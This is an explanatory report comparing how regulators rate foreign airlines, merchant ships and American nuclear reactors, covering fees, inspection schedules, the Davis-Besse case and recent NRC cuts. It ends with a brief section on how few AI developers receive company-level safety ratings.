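Other Algerian airlines can still fly to Europe, even though a 2025 ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in the country's oversight and the regulator had completed only 12 per cent of the agreed fixes in three main areas. A weak regulator does not automatically lead to a ban on all of a country's airlines, and the committee has to judge each case.

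### How Kyrgyzstan got off

The same update removed every airline certified in Kyrgyzstan from the list, almost 20 years after the Commission banned them. Kyrgyzstan began reforming its regulator in 2022. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the regulator reassessed all the country's airlines under new rules, and the number with a valid certificate fell from 21 to eight.

An EU team then spent five days in the country in March and visited two of the eight airlines. It made 23 observations and 12 recommendations. By the hearing in May, the Kyrgyz regulator reported that it had dealt with 19 of the observations and seven of the recommendations. The committee was satisfied, but it will still review Kyrgyzstan's progress before each of its meetings.

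An airline removed from the list is not automatically authorised to fly to Europe. The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026) notes that each airline still needs its own approval before it can start regular flights. Until then, a Kyrgyz airline is neither banned nor authorised, like most airlines that have never tried to fly to Europe.

### Staff and fees

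Airlines have paid for their own assessments since 1 January 2026. EASA charges an application fee and an annual monitoring fee, plus extra fees for further assessment such as meetings and audits. An airline that doesn't pay can lose its authorisation.

EASA proposed the charges because of its growing deficit, according to *EBAA Responds to EASA’s TCO Fee Proposal* (Agko, 2025), an objection from a business aviation trade group. Under the proposal, an application would cost €750 to €3,000 and monitoring €1,500 to €6,000 a year, depending on operator type and fleet size. The trade group considered the charges too crude and too expensive for small operators.

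These are small sums for an airline and would pay for little scrutiny. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets EASA's hourly rate at €347, with the aim that fees cover the full cost of the work. At that rate, even the highest proposed application fee would pay for less than nine hours. If we assume that 1,000 airlines pay an average of €3,000 a year for monitoring, the €3 million total would pay for about 8,600 hours, or roughly five full-time staff. The system can run on so little because most applicants only go through a desk review and airlines' home regulators are supposed to do the day-to-day inspection.

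The airline pays for its own assessment, as in the audits of Indian factories, but it can't switch to a more lenient assessor because EASA is the only one. EASA's fees also don't make leniency profitable. If it rejects an application, it refunds the flat fee and bills the airline for the hours worked instead.

The Air Safety List needs separate staff, including the national experts on the committee and the teams that visit banned countries. Taxpayers presumably cover most of the cost. The EU also pays to help some countries get off the list, and EASA has set aside €2 million for Tanzania.

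### America rates the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began work on its ratings of foreign regulators after a foreign airline had a major accident in New York in 1990, according to an FAA order. In the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, Category 1 means that a country's authority licenses and oversees airlines in line with ICAO standards, and Category 2 means that it does not. The FAA once used three categories (acceptable, conditional and unacceptable) but merged the lower two in 2000. Its counterpart for trucks is still debating whether to do the same.

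Airlines from a country in Category 2 can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Costa Rica's airlines faced this limit when the country dropped to Category 2 after an assessment in 2018. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) shows that by April 2025 Costa Rica was back in Category 1, while Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2.

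A freeze is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because an airline that already has ten flights a week can keep flying them while a possibly safer rival from the same country can't start any. But a freeze doesn't strand passengers or end a country's existing air service, which may make officials more willing to impose one. It also puts pressure on that country's government, because its airlines can't grow in the American market until its regulator improves.

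The FAA eventually drops countries without air service to the United States from its ratings. Under its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the agency removes a country if for four years none of its airlines has flown to the United States or sold seats through a partnership with an American airline, and its aviation authority has had little contact with the FAA. The agency does this because its old assessment may no longer be accurate. A country missing from the list is therefore unrated. OPSGROUP gives the example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which is not on the American list, although the EU bans all of its airlines.

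| | EU authorisation | EU Air Safety List | US categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | Each airline | An airline or its regulator | The regulator |
| Effect of a bad result | No commercial flights to the EU | No flights to, from or over the EU | No new flights to the United States |
| Airlines that do not fly there | Need not apply | Can still be on the list | Their country drops off after four years |

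On the European list, 16 judgements about regulators cover 126 named airlines, or about eight airlines per judgement. Rating a regulator can also improve airlines that the rater never visits. In Kyrgyzstan, for example, the national regulator decided which 13 airlines lost their certificates, and the EU team examined only two of the airlines that kept theirs.

The weakness of the American categories is that every airline in a country gets the same rating, so a careless airline with a good regulator is rated the same as its best competitor. Europe can catch that airline when it applies for permission or when inspectors examine its aircraft. This is a strong reason to assess both the regulator and the firm.

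### What a pass does not tell passengers

A pass-fail rating suits a border, where officials have to let an aircraft in or keep it out. It also gives airlines a strong reason to comply, because one that fails loses the whole European market at once. But airlines that pass can still differ widely in safety.

TAAG, the Angolan airline exempt from its country's ban, has been under heightened surveillance since November 2024 because of serious unresolved problems. EASA's auditors recorded 16 findings in April 2025. A year later, they confirmed that TAAG had corrected the most serious one but found 12 new breaches. TAAG has kept its authorisation, and the list of bans does not show passengers how its record differs from that of an airline with no safety problems. The Commission explains the difference in the text of a 20-page regulation.

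An airline that has passed also gets little public credit for improving further. Its next assessment may be quicker and cheaper, since EASA adjusts its scrutiny to its confidence in each airline, but customers do not see that confidence level. EASA could publish it as a grade, but a desk review of a few hours is weak evidence for ranking hundreds of airlines, and an airline given a B would have good reason to dispute the grade.

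Within the EU, the ban protects passengers even if they have never heard of it. Elsewhere, for example on a domestic flight in Nepal, the list can protect European travellers only if they read it. In a survey in early 2026, half of Europeans knew about the list, but only 12 per cent checked it before flying, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Only 8 per cent said they would still book with a listed airline. The Commission describes this as a clear impact on behaviour, but the figure reflects only what people said they would do, and most of them would not know that the airline was on the list.

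The survey did not measure accidents or passenger numbers. Individual countries offer some evidence that the list has an effect. When the EU banned all Tanzanian airlines in June 2025, Tanzania gave foreign airlines extra rights to fly there to limit the disruption, and kept the measures in place until the end of October 2026. Kyrgyzstan's reforms addressed the faults that had led to its ban, but they began 16 years after the ban, so the ban alone was evidently not enough to bring quick change.

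## Merchant ships: a risk profile for every vessel

European ports give every foreign ship that calls a high, standard or low risk profile and use it to decide when to inspect. Unlike foreign airlines flying to the EU, the ships do not have to apply for a safety authorisation. The profile is a prediction based on existing records, so a port can have one before its inspectors have seen the ship.

The system belongs to the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement in force since 1982. Its 27 members cover most of coastal Europe plus Canada, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*, though Russia is suspended. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, is mainly responsible for enforcing international safety rules on board. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023) notes that some flag states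 tolerate substandard ships or fail to police them. Treaties therefore also let ports inspect visiting ships.

### How a ship gets its points

A shared database called THETIS recalculates every ship's risk profile overnight, according to Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*. The Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris MOU on Port State Control* (2019) lists the current points. New points apply from July 2027 under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024).

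| What earns points | Now | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 1 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 |
| Flag state with a poor record | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Classification society with a poor record | 1 | 1 |
| Managing company with a poor record | 2 | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 1 |
| More than six deficiencies in one inspection | 0 | 1 |
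| More than two environmental deficiencies in one inspection | 0 | 1 |
| Highest possible total | 9 | 10 |

A classification society is an organisation that surveys ships and often issues safety certificates on behalf of flag states. A deficiency is a fault that an inspector records, and a detention keeps a ship in port until someone fixes its dangerous deficiencies.

Five points make a ship high risk. A low-risk ship must meet a separate list of conditions, including top marks for its flag, classification society and company. It also needs at least one inspection in the past 36 months, with no detentions and no more than five deficiencies at any one inspection. All other ships are standard risk.

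The Heron, an invented bulk carrier, is 18 years old and registered in Vanuatu. It gets two points for its type, one for its age and two for its flag. Its classification society and company have medium records, which add no points, and neither does its single detention, so it has five points and is high risk. Under the 2027 table it would get one point fewer for its type, but one past inspection with eight deficiencies would add a point, so its total would still be five.

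The company's record covers all the ships it manages, so a bad inspection of one can change the profile of another. The database compares the company's deficiencies and detentions per inspection with the regional averages. If the company's detention rate is more than two percentage points above average, every ship it manages gets two points.

That rule is hard on small companies. The regional average is about 4 per cent, so the limit is about 6 per cent. A company whose only ship is detained once in three inspections has a detention rate of 33 per cent, while a large company with one detention in 60 inspections has a rate of 1.7 per cent. The truck regulator's automated system has too little data on most small firms to flag them, but the ship formula requires no minimum amount of data, so it can mark a company down for a single detention.

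A company with no inspections in 36 months counts as "medium" and adds no points. A ship without a record can therefore be standard or high risk, but not low risk.

### From profile to inspection

Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* gives these intervals since a ship's last inspection in the region:

| Profile | Ports may inspect after | Ports must inspect after |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 5 months | 6 months |
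| Standard risk | 10 months | 12 months |
| Low risk | 24 months | 36 months |

The Heron is therefore due twice a year for an "expanded" inspection, which covers 14 areas, from fire safety to living conditions. Ports must also inspect some ships regardless of the timetable, such as a ship that has had a collision on its way in or one that the port cannot find in the database.

Suppose a region has 100 high-risk ships, 600 standard-risk and 300 low-risk, and that inspectors would find grounds to detain 15 per cent of the high-risk ships, 4 per cent of the standard-risk and 1 per cent of the low-risk. Inspecting high-risk ships twice a year, standard-risk ships once a year and low-risk ships once every three years takes 900 inspections a year and produces 55 detentions (30 + 24 + 1). Spreading the same 900 inspections evenly over all the ships would produce about 38. The gain requires no extra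 staff, but it depends on the profiles being right, and there would be no gain if all three groups had the same detention rate.

Each country's share of the inspections depends on how many ships call there. Ports can miss some inspections that are due without breaking the rules. From 2027, EU countries will normally be allowed to miss up to 10 per cent, or 40 per cent if the number of ships due for inspection there exceeds the country's share.

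### The white, grey and black lists

The flag points come from the *White, Grey and Black List*, a public list that the Paris MoU updates every year. The current edition, valid until 6 July 2027, has 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black, based on inspections from 2023 to 2025.

The method tests whether a flag's ships are detained significantly more or less often than a yardstick of 7 per cent. With N inspections, the two limits are

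upper limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

lower limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

where p is 0.07 and z is 1.645, the value for 95 per cent confidence. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit is black, one below the lower limit is white, and one in between is grey.

Ships from Vanuatu had 339 inspections. At a detention rate of 7 per cent, the expected number of detentions is 23.7, and the margin on either side is 0.5 + 1.645 × 4.70, or 8.2. The limits are therefore about 15.5 and 32. Vanuatu had 48 detentions, which is above the upper limit, so it is on the black list.

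The Paris MoU then repeats the test with yardsticks of 10 per cent, 13 per cent and so on to measure how bad a black flag is. Vanuatu's upper limit is 43.5 at 10 per cent and 54.8 at 13 per cent. Its 48 detentions fall two-fifths of the way between those limits, which gives it an "excess factor" of 2.40. A factor from 1 to 2 is "medium risk" and adds one point to a ship's profile, while Vanuatu's is "medium to high risk" and adds two.

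The white list is less exclusive than it sounds, because the benchmark detention rate is well above the actual average. Panama is on the list with 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, a rate of 5.9 per cent. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* describes how Panama purged its registry after several years on the grey list. The purge may have helped, but Panama's detention rate rose from 5.2 per cent in 2024 to 5.4 per cent in 2025. Its return to the white list is probably partly due to 2022 dropping out of the three-year calculation.

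From July 2027, high, medium and low performance lists will replace the three colours. Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out the method for classification societies and describes it as consistent with the one for flags. A society is "high" if its detention rate is below average and "low" if the rate is at least twice the average. If the same limits apply to flags, Panama and Liberia (4.4 per cent) would both be medium, and none of their ships could be low risk. Those two flags accounted for a quarter of all inspections in 2025.

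### Flags with too few inspections

A flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on the current list. Kuwait had only 26, so it is unrated, even though none of its ships were detained. Its ships get no risk points for their flag, but they cannot be rated low risk, because that requires a flag on the white list. A flag with few ships can therefore miss the main reward for a good record.

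Under the formula, a flag with 30 inspections cannot qualify for the white list even if it has no detentions, because the lower limit does not rise above zero until a flag has about 50 inspections. The Paris MoU puts Canada (35 inspections) and Poland (43) on the white list anyway, apparently because neither had a detention.

The shipping industry's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2025 2026* (2026) separately marks flags that had no detentions but too few inspections to qualify. The new method for societies will list every society, with special criteria so that a single detention does not put a small one straight on the low list. The amended EU directive also calls for fairness to flags with small fleets.

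A flag's record also depends on the region. Sierra Leone is grey in Europe, with 10 detentions in 172 inspections. But Tokyo MOU's *Flag performance list 2025*, which covers the Asia-Pacific region, puts it in the lowest category, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections. Different ships visit the two regions, and European ports use only the European record when they profile a ship.

### Inspections, bans and who pays

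Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the latest totals:

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 |
| Different ships inspected | About 14,550 |
| Inspections that found deficiencies | 9,879 |
| Detentions | 688 |
| Ships refused access to the region's ports | 19 |

The detention rate has risen for two years, from 3.81 per cent in 2023 to 4.18 per cent. The Paris MoU found no particular type of fault behind the rise and sees it as a possible sign of falling standards. Better targeting or stricter inspectors could also raise the rate.

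Repeated detentions led to 33 of the 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, and failing to go to a repair yard as agreed led to another 11. Under the amended directive, a ship with a low-performance flag is banned after its third detention in 36 months, and other ships after their third in 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second at least a year, and a ship can eventually be banned permanently.

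National authorities employ the inspectors, so taxpayers presumably pay most of the cost. Britain charges owners for an inspection only if it ends in a detention, or if they request one to get a ban lifted, according to *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025). This spares owners of well-run ships the expense, but it also lets an authority collect money when its inspectors find serious faults.

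The European Maritime Safety Agency, an EU body, hosts and operates the database, and the Dutch infrastructure ministry provides the secretariat (Paris MoU (2026)). The secretariat has a staff of six. Members also share the agreement's operating costs.

### Whether the profiles find the right ships

The annual report breaks down detentions by flag and ship type but not by risk profile, so it allows only a partial test of whether the profile predicts detentions. Flag predicts them well. Ships from the ten black-listed flags accounted for 5 per cent of inspections in 2025 but 20 per cent of detentions. Their detention rate was 16.8 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for all other ships.

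That comparison is partly circular, because the 2025 detentions helped put those flags on the list. A better sign is that poor records persist. Nine of the ten flags had at least 20 inspections in 2025, and all nine had more than twice the average detention rate in both 2024 and 2025.

Ship type does badly as a predictor of detentions:

| Ship type | Points for type now | Detention rate in 2025 |
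|---|---|---|
| General cargo | 0 | 6.78% |
| Bulk carrier | 2 | 5.38% |
| Passenger ship | 2 | 3.40% |
| Oil tanker | 2 | 2.68% |
| Chemical tanker | 2 | 2.30% |
| Gas carrier | 2 | 1.40% |

A reasonable defence of the points for ship type is that an accident on a gas carrier or passenger ship could do far more harm than one on a small cargo ship. But a profile that mixes the likelihood of faults with the harm they could do is hard to check against detentions alone. Halving these points, as the EU will do, should bring the profile closer to a forecast of faults.

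All these figures have another bias. Inspectors know a ship's profile and examine high-risk ships more thoroughly, so they would probably find more faults on them even if the ships were no worse. In a fair test, inspectors would examine a random sample of ships with equal thoroughness, without knowing their profiles.

The evidence on accidents is weaker. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* repeats the Tokyo MoU's claim that accident rates in its region have fallen and correlate strongly with detention rates. Two rates that fall over the same years will correlate even if neither affects the other, and a regional trend cannot show whether the ships with the worst profiles have the most accidents.

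### Ships that stay out of reach

A port can inspect only the ships that visit it. The Paris MoU warns that some possibly substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without ever calling at a port. Such a ship could have an accident off a European coast before any European inspector has boarded it. The Paris MoU admits that inspections in port can do little about this and wants countries to share more information. Under the amended directive, EU countries are to give priority to ships that call only rarely, but this does not help with ships that never call.

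Some ships sail under false flags, with fraudulent registration papers. The Paris MoU is writing guidance for its inspectors on how to handle them.

### Changing flag or company

An owner can also improve a ship's profile without repairing anything. If the Heron moved from Vanuatu's register to Panama's, it would drop from five points to three and become standard risk. Its next compulsory inspection would be due after 12 months instead of six. Changing the managing company can have the same effect, because a new company with no inspections is rated medium.

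A ship can get up to nine points today. Five depend on its flag, classification society and company, all of which an owner can change, and only one depends on the ship's own inspection record. The 2027 table raises that to three out of ten, so the owner of a ship with many faults will find it harder to improve its risk profile by changing the other three. The EU says the new profile is meant to give more weight to environmental performance, but the added weight on inspection records may prove more useful.

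Bans are harder to escape. Under the British rules, a ban stays in force if the ship changes its flag or owner.

### Differences between inspectors

Inspectors use their judgement to decide whether a fault is dangerous enough to detain a ship, and a small difference in strictness can change a flag's colour. Suppose two flags have equally good ships and 500 inspections each, but one flag's ships mostly visit ports that detain 3 per cent of such ships and the other's mostly visit ports that detain 6 per cent. The first flag would have about 15 detentions and the second about 30. For 500 inspections, the limit between white and grey is about 25 detentions, so the first flag would be white and the second grey.

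The Paris MoU tries to reduce such differences through common training and minimum qualifications. A new inspector needs at least a year as a flag-state inspector or in supervised field training. From 2027 the EU will normally require at least two inspectors for an expanded inspection, which should reduce the influence of any one inspector's habits.

The Paris MoU has also stopped asking inspectors to judge whether a classification society was responsible for a serious fault. Since January 2026 they have instead recorded which certificate the fault relates to, and the new method for rating societies will count the detention against whichever society issued or endorsed that certificate.

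## American nuclear reactors: resident inspectors and fees paid by operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant it oversees. It assesses each of the country's 95 operating reactors every three months and publishes the results, so no reactor is unrated. The proposal to place federal examiners inside AI companies is partly modeled on these resident inspectors.

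The scheme, called the Reactor Oversight Process, began in April 2000. It replaced an older assessment that critics considered inconsistent and highly subjective, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's head of operations.

### How a reactor gets its colours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ROP Framework* divides safety into seven "cornerstones":

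| Cornerstone | Aim | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Prevent events that could lead to an accident | Unplanned shutdowns |
| Mitigating systems | Keep safety systems ready to respond | Failures of safety systems |
| Barrier integrity | Keep radioactive material contained | Leaks of cooling water |
| Emergency preparedness | Respond well to an accident | Performance in drills |
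| Occupational radiation safety | Protect workers | Control of exposure |
| Public radiation safety | Prevent harmful releases | Radioactive discharges |
| Security | Prevent sabotage and break-ins | Not published |

Operators report the performance indicators every quarter, and 16 of the indicators are public. Inspectors check the reported figures and examine areas the indicators do not cover. Each indicator and inspection finding is rated green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing seriousness.

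The indicator for unplanned shutdowns, for example, counts them per 7,000 hours of operation. A rate above 3 is white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red. A reactor with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5 (4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000), which is white.

For many inspection findings, analysts estimate how much a fault increased the chance of damage to the reactor core over a year:

| Colour | Increase in the chance of core damage |
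|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The rating also depends on how long a fault lasts. A fault that adds a risk of 1 in 5,000 over a full year is red, but if the operator fixes it after a month, the added risk is about 1 in 60,000 and the rating is yellow. Rating faults by added risk lets the NRC compare a broken pump and a faulty valve on one scale, which the truck regulator's points do not allow. However, the estimate depends on a model of the plant, and the NRC has to use other criteria for subjects such as security.

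### From colours to a response

A table called the action matrix turns the colours into one of five columns, each with a set response. In simplified form:

| Column | Typical reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Standard "baseline" inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results in a cornerstone | Extra inspection by the regional office |
| 3 | Three white results or one yellow in a cornerstone | Broader inspection by the regional office |
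| 4 | One red result or several yellow | Large inspection, with senior managers involved |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The reactor must shut down |

One red result puts a reactor in column 4 of the matrix even if everything else is green, whereas the AI Safety Index averages its results. Operators also know in advance what a bad result will lead to. The NRC now generally reserves fines for offences such as punishing whistleblowers or deliberately misreporting data.

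Most reactors are in column 1. One annual assessment, reposted in Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC Issues Annual Assessments for Nation's Nuclear Plants*, put six in column 2 and none in columns 3 to 5. The columns therefore identify the few reactors that need attention, but are of little help in judging which of two ordinary plants is safer.

Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, fell almost to the bottom of the matrix and later returned to the top. In March 2013 a temporary crane collapsed there and dropped a generator part weighing about 500 tons, killing a worker and cutting off outside power to one reactor. The NRC gave both reactors yellow findings in 2014. It later issued more yellow findings for faults in the plant's flood barriers, and in March 2015 it moved both reactors to column 4. A large team inspected the plant in early 2016, the operator committed to a list of improvements,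 and inspectors kept returning to check them. The reactors went back to column 1 in June 2018.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water.

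The NRC had rated the plant green and saw no need for extra inspections. The leak was far below the legal limit, so the indicator for leaks gave no warning, and no indicator measured corrosion. Inspectors had seen boric acid built up on the lid and rust particles repeatedly clogging the filters of radiation monitors near the reactor. They did not recognise what these signs meant, partly because they regarded the operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading assurances about its own inspections of the lid, and it later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over them.

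The NRC missed a chance to find the cavity sooner. After similar reactors developed cracked nozzles in 2001, its staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year, then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

The red finding came in 2003, a year after the discovery. By then the plant was under a special panel rather than the action matrix because, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, many of the indicators and baseline inspections do not apply to a reactor that is shut down. Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004 and returned to ordinary oversight in 2005.

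The NRC ordered regular inspections of reactor lids across the industry, trained its inspectors further on boric acid corrosion, and in 2006 gave safety culture more weight in its assessments. These changes were sensible, but they work best against the kind of fault that had already occurred. The leak had begun under the older rating system, which also failed to detect it. A rating based on known faults will stay green until someone finds the hidden one, and repeated green results can make people search less carefully.

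### Inspectors who live near the plant

The NRC started its resident inspector programme in 1978. It normally assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. They can walk through the plant on any day, talk to its staff and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

Resident inspectors also live in the same towns as the people they inspect. A resident who sees the same managers every day may start to take their word for things, or hesitate to report a problem that would make the next few years unpleasant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2022) therefore limits residents to seven years at a plant, discourages them from social activities that involve its employees, and requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Residents also inspect other sites, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resident Inspector*,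 and specialists from the regional offices visit the residents' own plants.

Residents used to be limited to five years at a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997) credited that limit with helping to keep them objective, but planned to try a seven-year limit to balance objectivity against experience. If residents always stayed for the maximum, the change would raise the average time a resident had already spent at the plant from two and a half years to three and a half.

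Inspectors' experience is worth protecting because reactors differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a blog post by a former NRC instructor, describes a recruit with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor whom the agency was training to work on the other type. It also cites a survey in which 19 per cent of respondents felt that the NRC did not properly consider expertise when assigning resident inspectors.

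The rules on friendships would not have helped much at Davis-Besse. The inspectors there may have got used to signs of trouble that they saw often. A visitor from another plant is more likely to ask about such signs.

### What each reactor costs to oversee

Operators pay for most of this oversight. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency has to recover its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the organisations it regulates. In fiscal 2026 it had to recover $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, or 84 per cent.

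| Per operating reactor, fiscal 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Annual fee for power reactors | $5,554,000 |
| Annual fee for spent fuel and decommissioning | $325,000 |
| Total annual fees | $5,879,000 |
| NRC budget for power reactors | About $7.2 million |
| NRC staff | About 21 posts |

The last two rows are averages. The NRC budgeted $682.4 million for power reactors, including some work on designs not yet built, and dividing that by 95 gives $7.2 million. The staff figure is based on the assumption that power reactors account for the same share of the agency's roughly 2,800 posts as of its budget, 70 per cent.

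For a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and runs 90 per cent of the time, the annual fees come to about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour. Few industries could spread the cost of 21 officials over so much output.

Inspection takes only a small part of the money. Before the recent cuts, the baseline programme took 2,018 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. At the NRC's hourly rate of $337, that is $680,000, or $340,000 per reactor, about 5 per cent of the average budget. Preparation and report writing would add to this. The rest of the budget pays for work such as licensing and research.

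The annual fee is the same for every operating reactor, whatever its size or rating. If one closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, the fee for each of the others would rise by about $59,000. The NRC bills inspections separately by the hour, so the operator of a plant in trouble pays for the extra inspections. A thousand additional hours would cost $337,000.

Operators, like foreign airlines in Europe, cannot switch to a more lenient assessor. Congress decides how much the NRC may spend, and the law limits increases in the annual fee. But operators have the same reason as New York's large AI developers to lobby for a smaller agency.

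### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, to make its inspections more efficient. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further and told it to reduce "unnecessary burdens" on operators. From July 2025, inspectors took the minimum number of samples that their procedures allowed. King then proposed much larger changes in February 2026:

| Baseline inspections | Hours a year per site, before | Proposed | Change |
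|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | -30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | -56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | -38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | -48% |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 | -50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | -38% |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with some changes, which are listed in Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026). King had wanted to replace the large engineering inspections, which averaged 280 hours a year, with a yearly one of 175 hours. The commissioners chose to hold it only every three years, which reduces the average by 79 per cent, to about 58 hours a year. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that other inspections could sample engineering work where necessary, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). King had also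 proposed dropping a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, but the commissioners kept it and made it smaller and less frequent.

In April they also approved security inspections that need about half as many resources as before. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long monitored the NRC, objected in a statement, *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), that the agency was phasing out its own programme of mock terrorist attacks, held at every plant every three years.

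Supporters of the cuts point to 25 years of improvement. King reports that the yearly number of events that could have led to core damage has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000, and that unplanned shutdowns have roughly halved. Since 2015, the average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70 per cent lower than before. Inspection hours had fallen by only 7 per cent over the life of the scheme. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver agreed that better performance justified less oversight, and attributed part of the improvement to equipment that plants added after the Fukushima disaster.

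Shutdown figures are good evidence because a shutdown is hard to hide or dispute. The number of findings is weaker evidence because it also depends on how hard inspectors look. Green findings reached their low point in 2020 and rose again afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted inspections that year, so the low count isn't good evidence that plants were safest then.

The same problem will make the new system hard to evaluate. Besides cutting hours, the commissioners raised the threshold for recording a green finding, so that most faults without an "actual impact" will count as minor. Operators must still correct them, but fewer will appear in public reports. The number of findings will probably fall even if plants get no safer. The change should reduce inconsistency among inspectors, a weakness of the old system, under which the NRC's regions recorded very different numbers of green findings.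 One formal objection to the change from inside the agency remains confidential.

An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). The employee did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, but did expect inspectors to overlook more. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, replied that the areas with the deepest cuts are mature and produce few findings. Stephen Burns, a former commissioner, saw nothing wrong with cuts in themselves but wanted the agency to check their effects carefully.

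Other critics worry more about the NRC's independence than about hours. The White House budget office can now review the agency's reactor safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the NRC, compared the danger to the situation in Japan before Fukushima, where a regulator too close to the operator let it largely regulate itself. Funding the NRC through fees doesn't protect it from this pressure, because the pressure comes from the government and not from the firms that pay the fees.

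Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, had left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reports that the agency's budget request for 2027 is $892.3 million, about 8 per cent less than in 2026.

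Operators will save little from the lighter inspections. Nieh put the savings in oversight at around $9 million and 40 full-time posts, in testimony quoted in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. The $9 million comes to about $95,000 per reactor, less than 2 per cent of its annual fees. The annual fee for power reactors rose by $235,000 in 2026, partly because of construction costs for an office move.

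Resident inspectors stay at every plant, but they will have to do more of the work that visiting specialists used to do. King's plan cut 773 hours in total, 232 from the residents' own baseline work and the rest, roughly 70 per cent, from other inspectors' work. Residents would spend 100 to 140 hours a year helping with engineering, security and other specialist inspections. Fewer outside inspectors will therefore visit the plants to provide a check on residents' familiarity.

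King acknowledged that without large team inspections the NRC may miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of declining safety. The plan also reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, which caused the hole at Davis-Besse. The commissioners want a review of the changes by December 2028 and have told staff they can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. The indicators might not show a slow leak like the one at Davis-Besse at all, though they would show a rise in unplanned shutdowns within months.

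## AI developers that nobody rates

The number of AI developers without a safety rating depends on who counts as a developer, because developers don't need a licence. Nuclear reactors in the United States do need one, so the regulator knows exactly how many there are to rate. Sixteen AI companies have a rating of the whole firm from the AI Safety Index, which grades nine, or SaferAI, which scored twelve, and five of them have both. The table compares these sixteen with three possible groups of developers.

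| Group | Members | In the AI Safety Index | Scored by SaferAI | Rated by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments | 20 | 7 | 12 | 14 (70%) |
| Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, mid-2025 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 8 (67%) |
| Publishers of open-weight models | Thousands at least | At most 9 | At most 12 | At most 16 (under 2%) |

These figures exclude AI Lab Watch, which last updated its scores in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. They also exclude tests such as Gray Swan's, which cover models from some other developers but don't score the developers themselves.

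The first two groups are small enough to name:

| | Seoul signatories | Above 10²⁵ operations |
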